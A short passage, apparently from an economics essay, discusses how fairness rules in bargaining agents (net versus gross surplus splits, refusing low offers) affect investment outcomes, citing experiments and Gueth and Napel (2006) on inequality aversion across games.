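Even agents with modest demands can fail to agree if one wants to divide the net surplus equally and the other the gross surplus. An investor's agent that accepts nothing below 80 loses 60 if it invests with a proposer's agent that never offers more than 50, and if it knows that limit, it does not invest. People often give way in such cases, as most of the Stockholm investors did, and more of these disputes would end in losses if agents' rules prevented them from doing so.

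The same disposition can also protect investors in one game and lower their return in another, as refusing unfair offers did in Haruvy and colleagues' experiment and the British one. Gueth and Napel (2006) argue in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* that which preferences survive depends on the whole mix of games people play. A model that bargains for suppliers in some deals and for their customers in others faces such a mix, so a developer who tested its sense of fairness only in the 60/100 game could easily choose the wrong disposition for it.
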